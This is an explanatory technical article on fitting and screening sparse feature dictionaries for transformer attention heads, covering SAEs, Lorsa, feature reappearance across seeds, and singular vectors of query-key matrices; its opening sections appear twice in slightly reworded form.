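# Selecting Stable Sparse Feature Dictionaries for Transformer Attention Heads

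## Attention heads, feature dictionaries and why they need screening

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. A sparse feature dictionary is a list of directions, called features, learned from data. It lets a researcher describe the heads' output as a sum of a few features, ideally ones with a recognisable meaning. Training a dictionary starts from random numbers, and a second run often gives a different list. Researchers therefore need to decide whether a feature is worth keeping before they base an explanation on it.

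### One token through an attention layer

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces induction heads with the example of a text that has already mentioned Harry Potter. When "Harry" appears again, these heads raise the chance of "Potter" because "Potter" followed "Harry" the last time.

When the layer starts, the token at position $t$ has a vector $x_t$ with $d$ entries. This is its part of the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each head $h$ multiplies the vectors by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token (normalisation and bias terms left out):

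$$q_t = x_t W_Q^h, \qquad k_s = x_s W_K^h, \qquad v_s = x_s W_V^h.$$

Queries and keys settle where information comes from. In an induction head, the query of the second "Harry" has a large dot product with the key of the earlier "Potter", because an earlier layer has already marked that token as one that followed "Harry". A softmax turns the dot products into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one over the current token and those before it:

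$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_h})}.$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in one head. The value vectors $v_s$ hold the content that the head moves, and the head's output is their weighted sum, $z_t^h = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s} v_s$. If nearly all the weight falls on "Potter", the output is nearly the value vector of "Potter".

The layer then joins the outputs of its $H$ heads into one vector, the concatenated head outputs $z_t = [z_t^1, \dots, z_t^H]$. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, 12 heads of 64 dimensions give a vector of 768 entries. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 heads of 128 dimensions give 4,096. A last matrix, the output projection $W_O$, maps this vector to the attention output, which the model adds to the residual stream:

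$$o_t = z_t W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_t^h W_O^h, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + o_t.$$

Elhage and colleagues emphasize the sum on the right. Each head has its own block of the output projection, so the heads work independently and their contributions add up.

Papers use "attention output" for different vectors, so comparing results by name can mislead. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, train what they call "Attention Output SAEs" on $z_t$, before the projection. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, reserve "attention output" for $o_t$.

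### Why researchers look for directions and not heads

Most attention heads can't be described by a single role. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten dictionary features most strongly tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model with about 100 million parameters. The ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. That figure rests on human judgement of ten features per head, and some of those features may be artefacts of the dictionary. But in one case the researchers checked the result without a dictionary. They wrote two synthetic datasets, one where the model has to copy a digit from earlier in the text and one where it has to complete a web address, and ablated (switched off) each head of layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

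Ablation alone could not have separated the two functions. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once, so the experiment shows that the head is important but not what it does.

A single function can also be spread across several heads. He et al. trained a replacement for attention layers made of thousands of small units, each writing along a single direction, and found that about 25% of the units were spread across several of the original heads. One unit in Pythia-160M, which predicts "you" by induction, was split almost equally between two heads in layer 5.

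The usual explanation is superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) define it as a network representing more independent features than it has neurons, with each feature assigned its own linear combination of neurons. This can work because most features are rare. Only a few are present at any token, so overlapping directions seldom interfere. A head with 64 dimensions can therefore respond to far more than 64 patterns. Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP layer (the other main kind of transformer layer, which processes each token separately) and left attention as an open question. Later findings by Kissane and by He fit the hypothesis but do not prove it.

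Mixed roles can reduce loss even without crowding. Bricken and colleagues give a toy calculation with one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for one input only, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens, for a loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two of the inputs, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The same calculation applies to any on-off component.

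The individual coordinates of a head's output don't help either, because we can rotate the head's value vectors and undo the rotation in its block of the output projection without changing what the model computes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes a similar point about the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect features to line up with the coordinates. We therefore have to consider directions in general and find the right ones.

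### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input from a few active features. Write $x$ for the activation vector under study, for example the concatenated head outputs at one token. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

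$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature stays off unless the input points far enough along its encoder direction. An active feature contributes its decoder direction $d_i$, a vector of length one, scaled by its activation $f_i$. The decoder directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features for the same 512 neurons.

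Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the activations and so pushes most features to zero. The decoder directions need a fixed length because otherwise the network could make the penalty almost zero by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions to compensate. The penalty also biases all positive activations toward zero, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes. For example, if the correct activation of a single feature is $c$, the loss $(c-f)^2 + \lambda f$ has its minimum at $f = c - \lambda/2$, which is always too low.

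Gao and colleagues use the TopK rule instead. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number kept can vary by token. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

Researchers judge the result by a handful of numbers. **L0** is the average number of active features per input. For the attention dictionaries that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small it lay between 3 and 21, depending on the layer. **Explained variance** compares the reconstruction error with the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

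$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than using the mean. A related measure, **loss recovered**, is the share of the model's predictive ability that survives when the reconstructions replace the original activations. Setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. The GPT-2 Small attention dictionaries scored between 76% and 99%. Even a high score can accompany a large drop in predictive ability. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% for their largest dictionary, fitted to the residual stream of GPT-4, but with the reconstructions in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute.

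Finally, some entries are **dead features**. Wang and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens, and they link the many dead features in attention dictionaries to the low effective rank of attention outputs. A hard cut-off misses some useless entries that still fire, but very rarely. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features in their MLP dictionaries that fired on roughly one token in ten million, and they could interpret almost none of them.

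### Why good reconstruction does not settle the matter

Suppose the activations are two-dimensional and spread evenly around the unit circle. Dictionary A has four features, pointing right, left, up and down. Dictionary B has the same four features rotated by 45 degrees. In both, each feature's encoder and decoder directions are the same, and there are no biases. The point $(0.6, 0.8)$ activates "right" at 0.6 and "up" at 0.8 in dictionary A. In dictionary B, it activates the up-right feature at 0.99 and the up-left feature at 0.14. In each dictionary, the sum of the feature directions, weighted by their activations, reconstructs the point exactly.

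The same goes for every other point on the circle. Both dictionaries have an explained variance of 1 and an L0 of 2. Their L1 penalties are also equal, since the average total activation is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ in each. Rotating by any other angle gives the same scores, so there are infinitely many tied dictionaries, and a training run will land on whichever one is closest to its random start.

Sparsity can decide between the two dictionaries if the data themselves are sparse. If all points lay on the horizontal and vertical axes, dictionary A would need one active feature per point and dictionary B two, so any preference for sparsity would select A. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) builds on a general theorem of this kind. Under one condition, two dictionaries that both reconstruct a rich enough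 dataset exactly, with at most $k$ active features per example, must be the same up to the order and scaling of their features. The condition is that neither dictionary can produce the same vector from two different sets of $k$ activations. The circle example fails this condition for $k=2$ because any four features would have to be linearly independent, which is impossible in a plane.

The theorem probably has limited reach in practice. It relies on a dataset of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, which is already 940,800 for a dictionary of 16 features with three active. Real dictionaries have thousands of features and never reconstruct perfectly. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs on real activations as evidence, not as a guarantee.

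## Attention heads, feature dictionaries and why they need screening

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). They keep a vector of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer, then use the results to predict the next token. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. A sparse feature dictionary is a list of directions, learned from data, that lets a researcher describe the heads' output as a sum of a few entries, ideally ones with a recognisable meaning. Training each dictionary starts from random numbers, and a second run often produces a different list, so researchers need to decide whether a feature is worth keeping before they base an explanation on it.

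### One token through an attention layer

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces induction heads with the example of a text that has mentioned Harry Potter and reaches "Harry" again. The heads raise the probability of "Potter" because it followed "Harry" the last time.

When the layer starts, the token at position $t$ has a vector $x_t$ with $d$ entries. This is its part of the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each head $h$ multiplies the vectors by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token (leaving out normalisation and bias terms):

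$$q_t = x_t W_Q^h, \qquad k_s = x_s W_K^h, \qquad v_s = x_s W_V^h.$$

Queries and keys settle where information comes from. In an induction head, the query of the second "Harry" has a large dot product with the key of the earlier "Potter", because an earlier layer has already marked that token as one that followed "Harry". A softmax turns the dot products into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one over the current token and those before it:

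$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_h})},$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in one head. The values hold the content that moves. The head output is their weighted sum, $z_t^h = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s} v_s$, so if nearly all the weight falls on "Potter", the head output is nearly the value vector of "Potter".

The layer then joins the outputs of its $H$ heads into one vector, the concatenated head outputs $z_t = [z_t^1, \dots, z_t^H]$. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, 12 heads of 64 dimensions give a vector of 768 entries. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 heads of 128 dimensions give 4,096. A last matrix, the output projection $W_O$, maps this vector to the attention output, which the model adds to the residual stream:

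$$o_t = z_t W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_t^h W_O^h, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + o_t.$$

Elhage and colleagues stress the sum on the right. Each head has its own block of the output projection, so the heads work independently and their contributions add up.

Papers use "attention output" for different vectors, which can mislead anyone comparing them. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) fit their "Attention Output SAEs" to $z_t$, before the projection. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) use "attention output" only for $o_t$.

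### Why researchers look for directions

Most attention heads can't be described by a single role. Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model with about 100 million parameters, and read the ten dictionary features most strongly tied to each head. In only 14 heads were all ten closely related, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. That figure depends on human judgement, and some of the features may be artefacts of the dictionary. In one case, the researchers checked the result without a dictionary. They wrote two synthetic datasets, one that requires the model to copy a digit from earlier in the text and another that requires it to complete a web address, and ablated (switched off) each head of layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both.

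Ablation alone could not have separated the two functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once, so the experiment shows that the head is important but not what it does.

Several heads can also share one job. He et al. trained a replacement for attention layers, made up of thousands of small units that each write along a single direction, and about 25% of the units were spread over several of the original heads. One unit in Pythia-160M, which predicts "you" by induction, was split almost equally between two heads of layer 5.

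The usual explanation is superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, define it as a network representing more independent features than it has neurons by assigning each feature its own linear combination of neurons. This can work because most features are rare, so only a few are present at any token and their overlapping directions seldom interfere. A head with 64 dimensions could therefore respond to far more than 64 patterns. Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP layer (the other main kind of layer in a transformer, which processes each token separately) and left attention as an open question. The attention results above came later and fit the hypothesis but do not prove it.

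Mixed roles can lower a model's loss even without crowding. Bricken and colleagues give a toy calculation with one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for a loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires for two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The calculation concerns a neuron, but it applies equally to any component that fires in the same on-off way.

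The individual coordinates of a head's output don't help either, because we can rotate the head's value vectors and undo the rotation in its block of the output projection without changing what the model computes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes a similar point about the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect features to line up with the coordinates. We therefore have to consider directions in general and find the right ones.

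### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input from a few active features. Write $x$ for the activation vector under study, for example the concatenated head outputs at one token. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

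$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature stays off unless the input points far enough along its encoder direction. An active feature contributes its decoder direction $d_i$, a unit vector, scaled by its activation $f_i$. The list of decoder directions is the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features for the same 512 neurons.

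Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the activations and so pushes most features to zero. The decoder directions need a fixed length because otherwise the network could make the penalty almost zero by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions to compensate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) notes that the penalty also biases all positive activations toward zero. For a single feature whose correct activation is $c$, the loss $(c-f)^2 + \lambda f$ has its minimum at $f = c - \lambda/2$, which is too low.

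Gao and colleagues instead use the TopK rule, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and they drop the L1 penalty from the loss. Among other variants, BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number kept can vary by token, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

Researchers judge the result by a handful of numbers. L0 is the average number of active features per input. For the attention dictionaries that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small it lay between 3 and 21, depending on the layer. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

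$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than using the mean. A related metric, loss recovered, measures how much of the model's predictive ability survives when the reconstructions replace the activations, on a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. The GPT-2 Small attention dictionaries scored between 76% and 99%. Even a high score can correspond to a substantial drop in prediction quality. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% for their largest dictionary, fitted to GPT-4's residual stream, yet with the reconstructions in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute.

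Some features in a dictionary do nothing. Wang and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens, and they link the many dead features in attention dictionaries to the low effective rank of attention outputs. A hard cut-off misses some useless features. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features in their MLP dictionaries that fired on roughly one token in ten million, and they could interpret almost none of them.

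### Why good reconstruction does not settle the matter

Suppose the activations are two-dimensional and spread evenly around the unit circle. Dictionary A has four features, pointing right, left, up and down. Dictionary B has the same four features turned by 45 degrees. In both, the encoder directions equal the decoder directions and there are no biases. The point $(0.6, 0.8)$ activates "right" at 0.6 and "up" at 0.8 in dictionary A. In dictionary B, it activates the up-right feature at about 0.99 and the up-left feature at about 0.14. In both dictionaries, adding the active features, each multiplied by its activation, gives back the point exactly.

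The same goes for every other point on the circle. Both dictionaries have an explained variance of 1 and an L0 of 2. Their L1 penalties are also equal, since the average total activation is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ in each. Any other angle of rotation gives the same scores, so infinitely many dictionaries are tied, and which one a training run reaches depends on its random start.

The tie breaks if the data are sparse. If all points lay on the horizontal and vertical axes, dictionary A would need one active feature per point and dictionary B would need two, so any preference for sparsity would pick out A. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) builds on a general theorem of this kind. If two dictionaries both reconstruct a rich enough dataset exactly, with at most $k$ active features per example, they must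 be the same up to the order and scaling of their features. The theorem assumes that neither dictionary can produce the same vector from two different sets of $k$ activations. The circle example doesn't meet this condition for $k=2$, because any four features would have to be linearly independent, which is impossible in a plane.

Real dictionaries are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem's dataset has $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, which is already 940,800 for 16 features with three active. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which dictionaries with thousands of features never achieve. Song and colleagues treat agreement between runs on real activations as empirical evidence, without a formal guarantee.

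Something like the circle seems to occur in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fitted dictionaries to the residual stream of GPT-2 from many random seeds, and the dictionaries shared only some of their features. The features that did not recur still filled much the same region of the space in each run, as if each run had used different axes for it. This result comes from the residual stream, so applying it to attention heads is an extrapolation.

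### Three questions to ask of a feature

To test whether features reappear, researchers refit the dictionary with the same settings but a different random seed, data order or data sample. They pick one dictionary as the anchor and compute a reappearance rate for each of its features, which is the share of refits that contain a close match. Gerasimov and colleagues accept a match when the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions is at least 0.7. The rate means little without a random baseline, the score that the same procedure gives when there is no learned structure to find. On the circle, for example, every feature of dictionary A has a match in every rotated copy, because any direction is within 45 degrees of one of four directions at right angles, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71. The reappearance rate would therefore be perfect even though the dictionaries differ by an arbitrary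 rotation.

Some authors would call these refits "resampling", but that word already has another meaning in work on SAEs. Bricken and colleagues use it for a method of reviving dead features within a single training run, which gives no second dictionary for comparison. At four set points in training, they find the features that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and give each one a new direction copied from an input that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

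A feature can be checked for consistency across training checkpoints, which are saved states of either the dictionary or the transformer. Song and colleagues track the agreement between dictionaries as they train, with the data held fixed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies how attention heads specialise as the transformer trains. A feature missing from an early dictionary checkpoint may only need more training steps, but if it is missing from dictionaries fitted to an early transformer checkpoint, the transformer may not have learned it yet.

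A feature can be screened by checking which heads and layers it draws on, and how evenly. This is easy with a dictionary fitted to concatenated head outputs, because each decoder direction splits into one slice per head. Concentration in one head does not show that a feature is good, nor is it necessary, since the "you" unit in Pythia-160M is a sensible feature that draws on two. But a random direction would be spread almost evenly across all the heads of a layer, so a feature spread that evenly needs other evidence in its favour.

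## Choosing where in the attention layer to fit a dictionary

Researchers can fit a separate dictionary to each head output $z_t^h$, one dictionary to the concatenated head outputs $z_t$, or one to the attention output $o_t$. They can also look for features in the queries and keys. This choice limits which tests are possible later. For example, a decoder direction splits into one slice per head only if the researcher fits the dictionary to $z_t$.

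### One head, all heads, or after the projection

A per-head dictionary has fewer dimensions to cover and suits questions about a head already known to matter, but it can't show that several heads share a feature, as two heads share the "you" induction unit. Separate dictionaries would at best contain one "you" feature each, and the researcher would have to match them afterwards, for example by checking which features fire on the same tokens. Kissane and colleagues joined the head outputs so that their method would still find features that combine several heads. They present this as a design argument, not as the result of a comparison.

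They also expected a dictionary of the attention output to contain the same features, since $o_t$ is a linear transformation of $z_t$. That is plausible for strong features, but training minimises squared error, and the projection changes which errors are large:

$$\lVert o_t - \hat{o}_t \rVert^2 = \lVert (z_t - \hat{z}_t)\, W_O \rVert^2.$$

Training on $o_t$ gives little weight to errors in directions that $W_O$ shrinks, whereas training on $z_t$ counts those errors in full, even though little of them reaches the rest of the model. Two well-trained dictionaries from the same layer can therefore differ solely because one was trained on $z_t$ and the other on $o_t$.

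The projection also adds the heads together, so a decoder direction fitted to $o_t$ has no per-head slices. Where $W_O$ is invertible, we can map the direction back to $z_t$, but the inverse magnifies noise in the directions that $W_O$ shrinks. But the attention outputs of all layers lie in the residual stream, so we can compare directions from different layers by cosine similarity. We can't do this with the concatenated head outputs, because their coordinates are unrelated across layers. Both sites are in common use. Wang and colleagues note that the public Gemma Scope collection has attention dictionaries fitted to $z_t$, while Llama Scope has dictionaries fitted to $o_t$.

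### What dictionaries of concatenated head outputs contain

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE for each layer of GPT-2 Small. Most had 24,576 features, or 32 per dimension, and those for layers 5 and 7 had twice as many. Two of the authors inspected 30 randomly chosen live features per layer for interpretability. For each feature, they looked at the 20 texts that activated it most strongly and at a sample of weaker activations. They called the feature interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern throughout.

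| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
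| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |

On average across layers, 80% of the features are interpretable. With 30 features per layer, most differences between layers could be due to chance, but the drop from layer 4 to layer 8 is too large for that. The percentages exclude features that fired less than once in 100,000 inputs, so they describe only the live part of the dictionary.

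Loss recovered is also hard to compare across locations, because setting the whole residual stream to zero raises the loss far more than zeroing one attention layer. A residual-stream dictionary can therefore score higher while adding more to the model's loss. Kissane and colleagues recommend also recording the raw loss with and without the dictionary in place.

The estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several roles also depends on the site. The researchers chose ten features for each head by ranking the layer's features by how much of each decoder direction falls in that head's slice. This ranking favours features that other heads barely contribute to, so the ten are not a representative sample of what the head does.

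The dictionaries also led to findings that the researchers could confirm without using the dictionaries. Layer 5 has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, that had seemed redundant. The top features of head 5.1 fired only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. In real examples of such matches, the researchers replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43.

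A second case is indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task in which the model reads that John and Mary went to a shop and John gave a drink to someone, and has to name Mary. Three layer-5 features mattered for the answer, and all seemed to track whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and". To test this, the researchers replaced the layers' outputs at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name when the alterations changed the names and the surrounding text but not the position relative to "and", and 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

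### Features of queries and keys

Dictionaries of head outputs describe what the heads write. They leave open why a head attended to one token and not another, which Kissane and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. A common approach is to take a dictionary of the residual stream as it enters the layer and see how its features interact inside a head. If $d_i$ is active at the query token and $d_j$ at the key token, each with activation one, the pair contributes

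$$c_{ij}^h = (d_i W_Q^h) \cdot (d_j W_K^h)$$

to their dot product. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) computes these coefficients with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that has one shared set of features and a separate decoder for each layer. The coefficients were quite sparse, and for two positions in an example text one pair was much stronger than any other. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, likewise explain attention patterns through pairs of query-side and key-side features.

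There isn't always such a clear winner. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the number of interacting feature pairs can grow quadratically. With 50 active features at each token, 2,500 pairs contribute to a single attention score. The paper also warns that the features that most influence a head's output may not be the ones that determine its attention.

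A large coefficient doesn't guarantee attention either, because a key's share of attention also depends on the other keys' scores. A key with a score of 5 gets nearly all the attention if the only other key scores 1, but less than 1% if the other key scores 10. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies the softmax across the features themselves, as if each were a key, to measure the share each would get. This is a simulation, because the whole dictionary never appears as competing keys in a real text.

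The main drawback for stability tests is that these query-key features come from a dictionary of the residual stream. A pair may fail to reappear in a refit because that dictionary changed, even if the head's behaviour is well defined. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) avoids this problem with a method that finds query-key features without an SAE or any training.

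### Low-rank sparse attention

The replacement layer of He and colleagues, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), learns where to attend and what to write together. It takes the same input as the original attention layer and learns to predict the attention output. Each of its thousands of units works like a small attention head:

1. The unit computes queries and keys from the layer's input, and a softmax turns them into attention weights $a_{t,s}^u$, as in an ordinary head.
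2. Its value at each token is a single number, $v_s^u = x_s \cdot w_v^u$, so it reads only one direction of the residual stream.
3. Its activation is the weighted sum of those numbers, $z_t^u = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}^u v_s^u$.
4. At each token, Lorsa keeps the $K$ units with the largest activations and adds up their output directions, $\hat{o}_t = \sum_{u \in \text{top } K} z_t^u w_o^u$.

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{o}_t$ and $o_t$. Each layer has about 6,000 units in Pythia-160M, of which 64 are active at any token, and about 32,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, of which 128 are active.

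The output directions $w_o^u$ serve the same role as an SAE's decoder directions, but a Lorsa unit activates differently from an SAE feature. An SAE feature responds to the combined outputs of all heads at one token, so tracing it back to earlier tokens requires adding up contributions from every head. A Lorsa unit has a single attention pattern, so the terms $a_{t,s}^u v_s^u$ show directly which earlier tokens activated it. This is useful when several original heads compute a feature together and no single head's pattern explains it.

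Each unit has one-dimensional values and outputs but full-size queries and keys. He and colleagues tried giving the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, but performance fell sharply. They instead reduced the number of parameters by sharing query and key weights between units. In Pythia-160M, every 64 units share one set of these weights, which leaves 96 independent sets per layer. Performance also fell when there were fewer independent sets than original heads. Freezing the sets at the original heads' weights left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when they were trained from random weights, so the trained sets are more than copies of the originals.

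Lorsa's units are about as interpretable as SAE features. He et al. had GPT-4o write explanations of both and then use them to predict activations and attention patterns. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and lower in three. Most entries in both dictionaries were inactive, and the two methods' reconstruction errors were correlated in size and direction. Because the methods share these weaknesses, agreement between an SAE and a Lorsa model of the same layer is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods.

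Other projects have since used Lorsa. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports explained variance above 0.6 for all its replacement layers, with lower values for Lorsa in the middle of the network. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a version for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, combined with sparse replacements for the MLP layers. One Lorsa dictionary on Neuronpedia has 16,000 units per layer and keeps 64 active.

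A stability test of Lorsa should compare the units' output directions, their value directions, and their attention weights on the same texts. Comparing output directions alone is not enough, because units from two runs can write the same direction while attending to different tokens.

### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

For queries and keys there is a way to get candidate features without training a dictionary at all. The score between two tokens depends on the weights only through the product $\Omega^h = W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top$. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple parts, which gives (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$)

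$$q_t \cdot k_s = x_t\, \Omega^h x_s^\top = \sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, (x_t \cdot u_k)(x_s \cdot v_k).$$

Each part of the singular value decomposition multiplies the query token's component along a direction $u_k$, the key token's component along a direction $v_k$, and a singular value $\sigma_k \ge 0$. A head of 64 dimensions has at most 64 such pairs of directions. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, so its existence doesn't show that the directions mean anything.

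Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, work out when they do. They assume that tokens are sums of features and that a head should attend when feature $x_1$ is in the query token and $y_1$ in the key token. Under these assumptions they prove that training leaves $\Omega^h$ with a single pair of singular vectors. On the query side,

$$u_1 \propto (XX^\top)^{-1} x_1,$$

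where the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur in the query token. The key side has the same form. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, $XX^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and $u_1$ points exactly along $x_1$.

With uneven features, the singular vector turns away from the feature's neighbours. Suppose the only features are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives $u_1 \propto (1, -0.75)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $x_1$ and zero with $x_2$. The singular vector is therefore a good detector for $x_1$, but it doesn't point in the same direction as $x_1$. Multiplying it by $XX^\top$ recovers $x_1$, provided we can estimate that matrix. Franco and colleagues also prove that alignment approximately holds if the overlaps between features are small enough.

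Several features can align with singular vectors at once only if the features are nearly orthogonal, because singular vectors are orthogonal to each other. In a toy model that learned its features and attention weights together, the features moved into such an arrangement during training. The model had 100 true features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to respond to 20 pairs of them. All 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors. In another toy experiment, Franco and colleagues fixed the features and made them about as uneven as GPT-2's, which they estimated from SAE features. The average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

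Alignment gets worse when a head responds to more features than it has dimensions. In the toy model, some features then shared singular vectors, though most singular vectors still aligned. The toy pairs also had clearly different strengths. If two pairs had equal singular values, we could rotate their singular vectors together without changing $\Omega^h$, and the decomposition would not single out either feature. This is the same kind of tie as in the circle example.

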